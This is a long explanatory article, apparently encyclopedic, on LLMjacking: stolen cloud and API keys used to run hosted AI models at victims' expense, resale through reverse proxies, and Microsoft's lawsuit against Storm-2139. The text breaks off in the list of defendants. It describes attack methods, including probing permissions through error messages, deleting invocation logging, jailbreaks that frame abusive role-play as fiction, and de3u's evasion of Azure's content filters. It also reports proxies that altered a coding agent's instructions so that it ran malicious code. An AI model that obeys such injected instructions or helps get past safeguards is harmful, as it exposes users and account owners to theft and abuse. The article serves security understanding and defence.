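# LLMjacking: the use of stolen credentials to run hosted AI models

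## What LLMjacking is and how a stolen credential gives access to a model

LLMjacking is the unauthorised use of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, through someone else's account, so that the account holder pays. The security company Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024. Typically, an attacker obtains a credential (a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to a cloud provider), finds out which AI models it gives access to, and starts sending requests. The attacker does not copy the model and may have no interest in the victim's files.

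LLMjacking depends on how companies sell AI. Many of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on a provider's computers and customers pay to use them over the internet. A customer can buy access directly from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or go through a cloud company that offers several developers' models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Anthropic's Claude and many other models through Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text about a word or part of a word long, and charge for both the question (input) and the answer (output). In May 2024 Claude 2 on Bedrock cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. At those prices a single question costs very little, but a few hundred questions a minute, all day, add up to a large bill.

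Programs log in to these services with a key, rather than a password and a code sent to a phone. OpenAI issues API keys (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another), and AWS issues access keys, each made up of an identifier and a secret. Anyone who has the key can act as the account's owner, within the permissions the owner gave it. AWS's long-term keys don't expire, so a copy that leaked two years ago may still work.

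AWS CloudTrail logs this traffic automatically from the day a customer opens an account. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, it records who made each request, when, from which IP address, and for which model. For streamed responses, it now also records the number of tokens. It does not record the text of requests or responses. Invocation logging stores both in full, but it is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. An owner who never turned it on can see that someone called a model thousands of times overnight but can't find out what they asked.

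Attackers were stealing computing power before LLMjacking. In cryptojacking, they run cryptocurrency-mining software on hijacked machines and keep the coins while the victim pays for the electricity or cloud time. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the cloud security vendor Permiso, reports that for years thieves of AWS keys first tried to send spam through Amazon's email service, rent machines for mining, and widen their own permissions. In 2024, they added Bedrock to those first targets. Attackers now combine the old and new uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a case from the security company Darktrace in which one AWS user's credentials were used to check the account's email-sending quota and to try to list and call Bedrock's models, all in a single burst of unusual activity. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) classifies both mining and model abuse as "cloud resource hijacking".

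Cryptojacking and LLMjacking affect the victim in much the same way, but they differ for the attacker, and the difference shapes the rest of the scheme. A cryptojacker has to start machines and install mining software on them, but the cryptocurrency they produce is already money. An LLMjacker installs nothing and only has to send requests to the model, but its answers have no market price, so they are valuable only if someone wants them.

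### Before the name

People were running AI models on stolen keys well before Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking. In June 2023, Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* described a member of a ChatGPT server on Discord who had collected OpenAI keys from Replit, a collaborative coding site where projects are public by default and some users had left keys in their code. In March, the same person had claimed to have found over 1,000 working keys after looking through about half of the search results. Only that person's claim supports the number, but screenshots show one stolen account with a usage limit of $150,000, of which $1,039.37 had been used that month. The person gave the access away, partly through a second Discord server with 531 members, and called it "just borrowing". OpenAI told Vice that it scans large public code repositories and revokes any of its keys that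 it finds there.

That story has every element of the later definition except the cloud provider in the middle. In the cloud, Permiso says it first saw malicious use of Bedrock on 20 February 2024, at a client whose access key had leaked. That was eleven weeks before Sysdig's report, although Permiso published the date afterwards, in a timeline that runs to October. Sysdig claims the term in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), but the practice is at least a year older than the term.

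### The Laravel case

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a post on Sysdig's blog dated 6 May, describes the case that gave the practice its name. The case began with a website running an out-of-date version of Laravel, a popular framework for building web applications. That version had a flaw catalogued as CVE-2021-3129. *Known Exploited Vulnerability* (WA SOC, 2023), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, places the flaw in a component called Ignition. On sites left in debug mode, it lets a remote attacker run code on the server without logging in. The advisory scores its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. That was in September 2023, so the server's owner had months of warning.

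Someone who can run code on a server can usually read whatever secrets its applications use. The attackers took AWS credentials from the machine. Brucato doesn't say exactly where they were stored, though the post's advice against storing secrets "in the clear" suggests they were unencrypted. After that, the attackers hardly needed the website, because they could access the cloud account directly from their own computers.

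They did so with a key checker, a script that tests stolen credentials to learn what each one opens. Sysdig's researchers found the script and saw that it covered ten services:

- AI21 Labs
- Anthropic
- AWS Bedrock
- Azure
- ElevenLabs
- MakerSuite
- Mistral
- OpenAI
- OpenRouter
- Google Cloud's Vertex AI

A tool that broad seems built to sort a mixed and growing collection of keys, since one batch of AWS credentials would hardly need it. During this phase, the script checked which models a key could reach, what quotas applied and, where possible, the logging settings, without sending any real prompts.

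To check whether stolen credentials could use Claude, the attackers sent Bedrock a request that was bound to fail and looked at which error came back. Requests to Claude 2 set a maximum length for the answer, from 1 to 1,000,000 tokens, and the attackers set it to minus one. If the credentials had no right to use Claude, AWS would have returned an "access denied" error. Instead it returned a "validation" error about the invalid length. A caller gets that error only after passing the permission check, so the attackers knew that the model was switched on and the key could use it. Claude wrote nothing, so there was no answer to bill for or notice. Permiso saw a simpler version of the check, in which attackers tried to call a model and looked at whether it worked.

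The attackers confined these probes to the AWS regions (groups of data centres) where Bedrock was available. They then checked whether Bedrock's invocation logging was on, and it was enabled for both of the storage places that AWS offers. Brucato writes that "in our setup" the researchers had turned on both to gather as much as they could. This sounds more like an account prepared for observation than a customer's, but the post does not confirm this. The attackers' reason for checking is clearer. Their key checker referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that, according to its documentation, will not use an AWS key with logging enabled, for the sake of "privacy".

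That same program is the main evidence on motive. A reverse proxy forwards users' requests to a model with its own stored keys, which the users never see. Besides the reference in the code, Sysdig saw a program trying to use the models that identified itself in the way OAI Reverse Proxy does. Brucato concludes from these traces, in the opening of the post, that the attackers "intend to sell LLM access to other cybercriminals". Later the post says only that a proxy like this *could* let attackers make money if they were building up an inventory of keys. It also mentions extracting training data as another possible motive, and it identifies no buyer or price. A proxy would suit a reseller very well, but it would also suit someone handing out free access, as the Discord pirate had done a year earlier. Resale was a reasonable inference in May 2024 but had not been established, though Infosecurity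 Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials* reported it as the aim of the attack.

### Where else the keys come from

Many keys are exposed in public, so attackers can get one without breaking into a web server. In the incidents that Permiso handled for clients, attackers almost always got in with an access key that someone had left on GitHub, where programmers publish and share code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Across all kinds of service, it found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code that year. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed secrets, and its counts don't measure how many of the keys still worked or ever reached a thief.

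Thieves can find and test a leaked key within minutes. Researchers at the security company Entro deliberately leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first probe arrived after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 at the fastest. When Permiso, another security company, planted a key on GitHub as bait, attackers also tried it within minutes. Most of the traffic to Entro's keys came from scripts, but some seemed to come from people using a browser. One visitor began by checking how much the account had been spending, presumably to judge what it was worth. Another checked which models were available nine times in a row. Hundreds of attempts to call models followed. Entro had restricted the keys so that none could get a response from a model, so the experiment is good evidence of the attackers' speed and intent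 but doesn't measure cost.

Keys also leak from storage. Sysdig traced a November 2025 intrusion to credentials in publicly readable folders of S3, Amazon's file-storage service. The attacker used Bedrock at the victim's expense and also started machines with graphics processors to train models, combining LLMjacking with the older theft of computing power. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, which reposts an analysis by the security company Fortinet, describes a leaked long-term key with full administrator rights, so the attacker who found it didn't need to break into anything else. The attacker created a new user inside the victim's account, subscribed that user to models through AWS's online marketplace, and began calling them.

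### How large the bill could get

The number that most people know about LLMjacking is $46,000 a day, and it comes from a multiplication in Brucato's post. By default, Bedrock let a customer process at most 500,000 Claude 2 tokens a minute in each region. Brucato took the average of the input and output prices, $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and assumed an attacker who ran at the limit without pause in four regions:

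500,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.016 = $8 a minute

$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The post calls this the worst case. It is a ceiling on what a thief could run up under the default limits, not a bill that anyone received. Reaching it would take an attacker with enough demand to use the full quota every minute for a day, without the victim or the provider noticing. The ceiling also depends on the mix of tokens, since the same volume would cost $23,040 if it were all input and $69,120 if it were all output. Brucato adds a harm not included in the figure: an attacker who uses up the whole quota also locks the owner out of their own models.

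In September 2024 Sysdig raised the figure to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. This is also an estimate, and a looser one, because Sysdig shows no calculation and describes the increase both as "nearly three-fold" and as "two to three times", which would put the total between about $92,000 and $138,000. Sysdig's researchers did measure requests, counting more than 85,000 from attackers to Bedrock over several months. Of these, 61,000 fell within three hours on 11 July 2024, or about 340 a minute. Sysdig did not convert these counts into dollars. Later writers have tended to leave out the conditions attached to the estimates. For example, the Fortinet analysis that Red Sky Alliance reposted presents both daily figures as the "victim exposure" found by research.

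### Switching models on and logs off

In the first case, the attackers used models that the victim had already enabled. At the time, an AWS customer had to request each Bedrock model before using it and, for some models, fill in a short form. Brucato thought this "more of a speed bump" than a barrier, and by September Sysdig had seen attackers get past it. They listed the available models, checked which were active, and requested the others in the victim's name. One such request, for a model from AI21 Labs, succeeded. The form submissions that Sysdig logged failed because the attackers had sent the form empty. Permiso saw attackers fill in the form, which asked for an organisation's name, its website and a reason for wanting the model. If the victim had already completed a form, the attackers reused it.

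The attackers also changed how they handled logs. In May they checked for invocation logging and avoided accounts that had it. In the later attacks they deleted the logging configuration, which takes a single command, and continued. This hides their subsequent prompts, but CloudTrail still records each call, the model called, and the deletion itself. Sysdig found that some attackers never checked the setting, which is largely why researchers have any prompts from these attacks to read.

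Bedrock has since dropped the activation step for most models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced on 15 October that customers in its commercial regions could use them immediately, and AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* confirms that the company has retired the activation command attackers used in 2024. The first call to another company's model now starts the subscription in the background, but according to AWS's *Request access to models*, this works only if the caller's permissions cover marketplace purchases and the account has a valid means of payment. The permissions on the key are therefore what protects a model today, and a thief who steals a key with broad permissions has one step fewer to take than in 2024.

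Anthropic's models are a partial exception. A new customer must still submit the form once, and AWS then grants access immediately. Customers who reach Claude through bedrock-mantle, a newer entry point to Bedrock, don't have to submit the form. Invocation logging doesn't cover bedrock-mantle either, so a caller who uses it leaves no stored prompts.

The use-case form did not stop an attacker in a May 2026 case described by CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike doesn't name the cloud provider, but the commands it lists are Bedrock's. The attacker tested the permissions of a long-term key, tried to call a model, and got an error because the account had not completed the form. The attacker then used the key to create a temporary session with administrator rights, named it to look like an ordinary login, probably opened the provider's web console, and submitted the form. Nearly 200,000 requests followed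 in two minutes, until the provider's rate limits sharply reduced the traffic. Many of those requests failed with validation errors, so fewer were answered, and CrowdStrike gives no figure for what they cost.

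## How stolen access is pooled and resold

A single stolen key is awkward to sell because the buyer could copy and resell it, the provider limits how many tokens can be processed with it per minute, and it stops working once the owner cancels it. Resellers avoid these problems by keeping the keys and selling access to a reverse proxy that uses them, the kind of program found in the Laravel case. To a customer, this access can look much like an ordinary subscription.

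### One request, from the user to the model and back

The customer gets a web address and a pass, a secret string that works only on that proxy. The customer enters both into a chat program, in the boxes meant for the provider's address and the customer's own API key. The program then sends every message to the proxy, usually with the conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory of earlier requests.

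*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on the security of such servers, describes the next steps. The proxy checks the pass, picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The provider receives a valid key, runs the model and charges the key's owner. The proxy then relays the answer as it arrives and records the number of tokens used. The provider sees the proxy's address instead of the customer's. Encryption protects the connections to and from the proxy but ends at the proxy itself, so its operator can read every question and answer.

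OAI Reverse Proxy adds the features that a reseller needs. According to the feature list by its developer, who goes by khanon, it works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Bedrock and Azure, and it translates requests written in OpenAI's format for the others, so one chat program can reach all of them. It also rotates through its keys, so when one reaches its rate limit, another can take the next request. If an owner cancels a key, the other keys still work, and customers may notice only a longer wait. The operator can create temporary user accounts, limit how many tokens each may use on a given model, and cut off a customer without changing the keys.

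Pooling also gives operators a reason to refuse AWS keys with invocation logging on, as OAI Reverse Proxy does. One such key would leave many customers' prompts and answers in the victim's account, where the victim could read them or pass them to the police. Logging may also mean that someone is watching the account. According to a case study of the 2024 attack reproduced in PromptRiskDB, the attackers checked the setting to avoid detection. Refusing these keys can protect customers' privacy only from the victim. khanon's list includes "prompt and completion logging" on the proxy itself, so the operator can still keep everything customers type.

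None of this open-source software is illegal to run, and a company could use it to share its own keys among its staff. Sysdig published a picture of a running copy in May 2024 but said no evidence tied that copy to the attack. To show that a proxy runs on stolen access, an investigator needs further evidence, such as a key traced to its owner or prices too low to cover the cost of the models.

### The proxies that Sysdig found

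Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (7 February 2025) reported more than 20 copies of OAI Reverse Proxy. Sysdig wrote that "over a dozen" proxies were using stolen credentials, but did not explain how it established the theft in each case. One copy held hundreds of keys for OpenAI, Google and Mistral, many of which Sysdig described only as "likely stolen".

Sysdig began tracing these proxies through its honeypots, cloud accounts it had set up as bait. In the logged prompts, an attacker asked a model to write a script for working with the proxies, and the prompts contained some of the proxies' addresses.

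Many of those addresses were temporary. Operators used a free Cloudflare service that gives a server a random four-word web address without registration. Visitors connect through Cloudflare and don't learn where the server is, and an operator who loses one address can quickly create another. Some operators scattered the four words around a web page for customers to reassemble, which kept programs that collect links from finding the full address. Another styled the page so that the text was almost unreadable until the visitor turned the styling off. Users shared the links on 4chan and Discord, often in communities devoted to role-play with AI characters.

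The operators kept up with new models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and a modified copy of OAI Reverse Proxy supported it within a few days. Its programmer added DeepSeek's R1 model on 21 January 2025, the day after that model's release. Support in the code doesn't show that anyone had stolen access to the models, but Sysdig also found DeepSeek keys loaded on several proxies, including 55 on one.

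### What one proxy's traffic cost

One operator sold a 30-day pass for $30 through an online storefront. The proxy behind it published running statistics that reset at every restart. When Sysdig captured them, 395,555 seconds (just over four and a half days) after the last restart, the proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.213 billion tokens. That averages about one prompt every three seconds and 336,000 tokens a minute, roughly a sixth of the rate Brucato assumed for the $46,080-a-day worst case.

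These counts measure actual use, unlike that worst case. The dollar figures are still estimates, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and the proxy recorded only their combined total for each model. The proxy priced every token as input and arrived at $21,868, which is too low according to a comment in its code. Sysdig used the average of the input and output prices and arrived at $49,596. Over the period, the two totals average about $4,800 and $10,800 a day.

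Most of the gap comes from Claude 3 Opus, the model with the most traffic. Its customers used 865.59 million tokens, and the two totals imply prices of $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million of output. The cost depends heavily on how much of the traffic was output:

| Share of tokens that are output | Average price per million tokens | Cost of the Opus traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the proxy's method) | $15 | $12,984 |
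| One tenth (an illustration) | $21 | about $18,180 |
| Half (Sysdig's method) | $45 | $38,952 |

Nobody measured what share of the tokens was output, but about a tenth is more plausible than half. Requests to this proxy averaged about 16,700 tokens across all its models. If half of those were output, the average answer would be more than 8,000 tokens, or several thousand words. A chat program that sends the whole conversation with each new message produces long inputs and comparatively short replies. Sysdig's figure of $49,596 is therefore probably well above the real cost, at least for Opus.

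Even the proxy's lower total may be too high. It priced the rest of the Claude traffic on AWS, 605 million tokens, at $8 per million, the input price of Claude 2 in May 2024. The statistics don't show which Claude models handled that traffic, and cheaper ones would bring the total down. However, the total leaves out the proxy's Google traffic, which it counted as free.

The snapshot can't show how much any one victim owed. It listed 32 OpenAI keys belonging to 13 organisations, two Google keys, one Azure key and one AWS key. Claude on AWS accounted for two thirds of the tokens and over four fifths of the proxy's dollar total. If all of that usage had gone through the single AWS key, its owner would have owed almost $18,000 at the proxy's prices. But other AWS keys may have stopped working or left the pool before Sysdig captured the page.

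The price of the pass is better evidence that someone else was paying. At a dollar a day per customer, an operator paying list prices would have needed about 4,800 customers to cover even the lower cost estimate. The number of passes sold is unknown, but 18 people were using the proxy at the moment of the snapshot.

Sysdig's post ends with much larger estimates, mostly hundreds of thousands of dollars a month for each provider. Sysdig got them by asking ChatGPT, so they are not evidence of what LLMjacking costs.

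### Operation Bizarre Bazaar and the wider meaning of LLMjacking

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, published in January 2026 by the security company Pillar Security, described a larger storefront (Cohen and Fogel, 2026). Cohen and Fogel reported that the storefront offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below official prices, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. They attributed it to a person using the alias "Hecker", partly because the site's administration page greeted visitors with that name.

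Pillar's evidence came from a honeypot that imitated badly secured AI servers. Bots scanned the internet for such servers. Computers connected to the storefront then tested the servers the bots found by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and checking the quality of the answers. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel infer that the operators either used the results of public scanning services such as Shodan or ran their own scanners.

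A longer version of the report, also by Cohen and Fogel, attributes the headline figure of 35,000 attack sessions to "multiple threat actors" over 40 days, so it is not a count of the storefront's attacks alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that Pillar could not link to the storefront. Pillar gives no figure for the storefront's own share. The reported average of 972 sessions a day doesn't fit the stated period, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day.

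The tests recorded by the honeypot show that someone connected with the storefront was looking for open servers, but not that a paying customer's request reached one. A server that runs a free, downloadable model can't supply Claude or GPT unless it also holds a key to them, so open servers alone are unlikely to explain the storefront's catalogue of 30 providers.

In a February 2026 review for Sysdig, Crystal Morin took the operation as confirmation that LLMjacking had become a commercial business. Her account of the marketplace retells Pillar's findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

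Both companies were by then using the term more broadly. In September 2024 Sysdig still tied it mainly to stolen cloud credentials. Morin's definition adds "exposed endpoints", which are servers that accept requests from anyone on the internet. These typically use Ollama or vLLM, programs for running a model on one's own hardware, with no password set. Pillar's definition also covers stealing data from a model's conversations and using AI systems to get into a company's network. The separate campaign in its honeypot data was of that last kind and looked for servers using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools.

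Taking over an open model server resembles the original scheme because a stranger uses the model at the owner's expense, but the attacker steals no credential and often no provider sends a bill. The owner pays for electricity and rented hardware and gets slower service. The machine's speed limits these losses, whereas a stolen cloud key can run up charges across several regions at once. Pillar's session count and Sysdig's 2024 count of 85,000 Bedrock requests therefore measure different things, even though both companies call the activity LLMjacking.

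A company's public chatbot falls between the two. A reseller can send its own customers' questions through an unprotected support bot without obtaining the company's key, and if the bot runs on a hosted model, the company still pays for every token.

### The resale market in 2026

By 2026 the sale of cheap model access had grown well beyond role-play communities. Much of the trade serves developers in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes "transfer stations", proxies that sell Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price and accept payment through WeChat or Alipay. They usually run on one-api or its offshoot new-api, both legitimate open-source tools for spreading requests across many keys, according to Simon Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard. *Where Is the Cost of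 Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of new-api, far more than resellers could account for.

How much of this access is stolen is the hardest thing to establish. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that nobody can profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, so many operators turn to stolen credentials. The first half of the argument is sound, but there are other ways to get tokens below full price. Qian lists several:

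- opening accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that each new one receives
- buying other people's unused quota
- exploiting company and university discounts
- dividing a $200 monthly subscription among several users, who together consume far more than $200 worth of tokens at the pay-per-use price

Qian also reports accounts bought with stolen credit cards, but says their share of the supply is difficult to verify. This crime differs from LLMjacking because the fraudster opens a new account and leaves the cardholder or the provider with the loss. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation for the identity company Okta, describes discounts that reached 70–90%. One reseller in that market had nearly 900 users, a count exposed by a configuration mistake. It relied on the $100 in bonus credit that AWS gives new customers, so a steep discount doesn't prove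 that a seller is using stolen keys.

Other evidence ties stolen keys to the trade more directly. Unit 42 says it has handled cases where attackers put exposed credentials into a transfer station within minutes, and that charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. In some cases it traced large volumes of malicious requests to sites running new-api. Unit 42 is describing its own clients' incidents and gives no names or invoices, but it reports actual charges, whereas the 2024 figures were daily ceilings. Kirk mentions a bill of nearly $1 million in very similar words, which may well be the same case.

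Kirk's own data shows where new keys could come from. Okta examined data that malware had copied from 5,871 computers and that someone released on Telegram in August 2026. It contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token (unrelated to the tokens that providers bill for) is the string that keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one can enter the account without a password or a code from the owner's phone.

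For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4. Crosley (2026), who worked from the full paper, reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the researchers posted the key in Chinese forums and chat groups that proxy operators frequent. The researchers could not always tell whether an operator, an unrelated person or someone further down a chain of resellers had used it. The experiment shows how much use a leaked key can attract, but not how many proxies depend on such keys.

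The researchers also set up weakly protected proxies as decoys. Other services added these to their own supply, and about two billion tokens passed through them. A customer may therefore be buying access that their reseller took from another reseller, whom the customer cannot see.

Buyers also can't be sure which model they are getting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resell model access without disclosing its source, 11 of them built mainly on one-api or new-api. They tested 24 models as sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those typical of the genuine model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers accessed it directly and about 37% through the resellers.

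*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 as sold by 20 services with the official versions. Answers differed noticeably at seven of the ten cheap services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more, though chance could explain the difference between the two groups in so small a sample (p = 0.07). Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count for identical requests. The researchers confirmed from their account balance at one of these services that it had charged them for the extra tokens. A reseller's figures are therefore weak evidence of what its customers used or what a victim lost. The paper doesn't establish where any of the services got their access.

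Some resellers also steal from their customers. Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent, an AI system that writes and executes code on the user's computer, through 28 paid and 400 free proxies. Nine proxies, including one paid service, altered the model's instructions to the agent so that it would run malicious code. Someone later used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted in traffic through 17 of the free proxies. It is unclear from the abstract whether anyone tried those credentials on Bedrock, but a developer who sends real keys through such a proxy gives them to a business that could resell them.

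## What stolen access was used for, and Microsoft's lawsuit

Victims of LLMjacking often can't tell what the thief asked the model. None of the affected clients that Permiso helped had turned on invocation logging, and most of what researchers know about how thieves use stolen access comes from accounts where the researchers had turned on logging themselves. Microsoft's lawsuit adds the perspective of a company whose service the thieves used.

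### What Sysdig's logs contained

Two bursts, one of 61,000 requests on 11 July 2024 and one of 15,000 on 24 July, made up nearly 90% of the Bedrock traffic that Sysdig counted. Most days had only a few hundred requests. About 95% of the content was role-play, much of it sexual, in which a user writes to an invented character and the model answers as that character.

Sysdig then narrowed the prompts to about 4,800, apparently by leaving out most of the role-play. It reports that 80% of prompts were in English, 10% in Korean, and the rest in Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. It doesn't make clear whether these percentages are for the full set or the smaller one.

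Among the other uses, one user wanted help with the last part of a puzzle to get a perfect score, though even that request told Claude to play a character. Others had the model read the text in images, mostly adult material. Another user had a model write a program that repeatedly asked Claude 3 Opus for conversations, discarded the refusals and saved the rest. The file names suggest this person was collecting synthetic conversations, perhaps to train another model. Sysdig treats the program only as an example of attackers using AI to write their tools.

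Sysdig also argues that stolen access helps people get around sanctions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies restricted their services in Russia, including for ordinary citizens, and Sysdig reasons that this created demand for illicit access. Its main evidence is one user's prompt, which contained a Russian-language description of a university project to build a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Sysdig used names in the text to place the user at a university in Russia. It believes the student reached Claude through a bot outside the country, which forwarded the prompts using stolen AWS credentials.

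Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian, but people write Russian in many countries, and it singles out this prompt as the one with enough detail to prove a Russian origin. The prompt doesn't reveal why the student used the bot. The bot was a way around the restrictions, but it may also have been free or very cheap, and the student may not have known that it ran on someone else's account. The case shows that stolen access reached at least one person in Russia, but it gives little indication of how large a market the sanctions created.

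### Permiso's honeypot

Permiso set up its honeypot because it couldn't tell from its clients' logs what attackers wanted from Bedrock. On 25 June 2024 it left an AWS access key in a file on GitHub. The key's account had invocation logging on. Attackers tried the key within minutes, and attempts came from twelve networks over the next six weeks.

Heavy use began on 5 August, when one attacker's requests jumped into the thousands. The account then processed more than 75,000 requests in two days, almost all from a single internet address in Moldova. Krebs on Security (2024) wrote that a sex-chat service was using the key within minutes, but Permiso's timeline puts 41 days between the first attempts and the surge.

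Almost all of these conversations were sexual, and a small share concerned the sexual abuse of children. Ian Ahl, who led threat research at Permiso, told Krebs on Security that much of the content was harmless role-play but that some users were acting out child sexual assault and rape. Permiso doesn't give a percentage for the conversations about child abuse. Claude would normally refuse such requests, so the operator used jailbreaks. According to Ahl, a typical jailbreak presents the conversation as fiction, for example as research for a book in which everyone is a consenting adult.

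AWS charged Permiso $3,500 for the whole experiment, mostly for those 75,000 requests, or less than five cents each. The bill would have kept growing if AWS had not blocked the account's use of Bedrock about 35 hours after the surge began. If nearly all the spending fell within those hours, the rate was about $2,400 a day, roughly a twentieth of the $46,080 worst case that Sysdig had calculated for Claude 2, even though the service handled about 36 requests a minute. The $3,500 is an actual charge for a known number of requests, unlike the worst case and the estimates for the $30 proxy.

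Permiso tried to find out who was behind the service. The address in Moldova hosted nothing public and did not help identify anyone. The jailbreaks led to online communities that share them, along with instructions for building role-play bots and links to reverse proxies. The characters' names were the best lead. Permiso searched for them on Chub AI, a site where people create, share and chat with AI characters, and found almost every one it looked for.

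Permiso called this link circumstantial and did not claim to have identified the service. Chub denied any part in the attacks. It told Krebs on Security that it only hosts the characters, that its own models run on its own hardware, and that anyone can use other chat programs to connect their own key to an outside model. That explanation fits the evidence too. The matching names mean the characters probably came from Chub, but they don't establish who held the stolen key, because anyone who registered with Chub could have copied its characters into another program and sent the conversations through a proxy.

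Chub removed a category of extreme characters, labelled "Not Safe for Life", shortly after Krebs on Security began reporting. The site's statistics still showed 3,006 characters with that label. This is some evidence of what Chub had been willing to host, but not of whose computing power it used.

It's also unclear whether anyone was paying. Ahl described a business in which subscribers pay for a chat service and the operator avoids the cost by using someone else's account. So many conversations coming from one address suggest a shared service, but the prompts don't show whether users paid, and a free proxy would have left much the same logs.

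### Who the logs leave out

Sysdig and Permiso could read prompts only from attackers who used an account with prompt logging enabled. Their data therefore excludes attackers who checked the setting and then avoided the account or turned logging off.

Permiso's case is odd because OAI Reverse Proxy, the program Permiso encountered most often at its clients, refuses by default to use AWS keys from accounts with logging turned on. Whoever ran the sex-chat service must have used different software or changed that setting. Ahl told Krebs on Security that at least some attackers "totally ignore" accounts with logging on because they don't want anyone to see what they're doing.

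This could bias the results in either direction. People with more serious crimes to hide have more reason to check for logging, so the logs may understate fraud or hacking. But a program popular with role-play communities also runs the check automatically, so the logs may be missing much ordinary role-play too.

Both samples also depend on a few heavy users. Role-play takes many requests because each line of a conversation is a new request, while someone who wants a single piece of malicious code may need only a handful. Sysdig's 95% is a share of content rather than people, and most of its requests came from two days. Permiso's result describes the customers of what was probably one service. The two studies may overlap, since the same internet address appears in both companies' published logs. They are good evidence that sexual role-play was a major use of stolen Bedrock access in mid-2024,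 but they don't measure what share of all attackers wanted it.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit concerns images rather than conversations. The account below comes from the company's filings and statements, and its claims are allegations unless a court order is mentioned.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service. It concluded that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but told the court that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of them. In a public statement the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft described the credentials as "scraped from public sources". The court filing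 is more cautious and leaves open the possibility of theft from private systems.

The scheme combined two programs. The first, de3u, gave users a page where they could request images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, without writing code. It passed each request to the second, a reverse proxy, which sent it to Azure with a stolen key. The proxy then saved a copy of the image on a rented server and returned the result to the user.

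Microsoft alleges de3u also helped users bypass Azure's safety measures. Azure checks both the request and the image for harmful content, and it rewrites requests for DALL-E to make them safer. De3u tried to prevent the rewriting and told users when the filter had rejected a request. Microsoft argues these features let the defendants learn how to bypass its filters. It says they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft kept the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings.

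Microsoft calls the proxy "custom-built" and says the defendants designed it to carry traffic from de3u to Azure. But the name and code addresses in the complaint suggest it is the more general OAI Reverse Proxy, and Microsoft itself accuses one defendant of adapting the program for Google's cloud. The case therefore depends less on the software than on the stolen keys and how the defendants used them.

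Besides running up charges, this kind of misuse can put a customer's account at risk. Azure's abuse monitoring links harmful requests to the account whose key was used, and Microsoft may suspend a customer for severe or repeated violations. A company whose key leaked could therefore have to explain images it did not request.

#### The defendants

Microsoft filed the suit on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia (case 1:24-cv-02323) against ten unidentified "John Does". The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website the company considered central to the operation. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

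The publicity set off arguments among people Microsoft suspected of belonging to the group. Some speculated online about who the defendants were, and others posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a group that might be stealing millions from Azure. These figures, the largest in the case, come from an anonymous informant who may have had a reason to shift suspicion.

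On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people and gave the network its own label, Storm-2139:

- Arian Yadegarnia, of Iran
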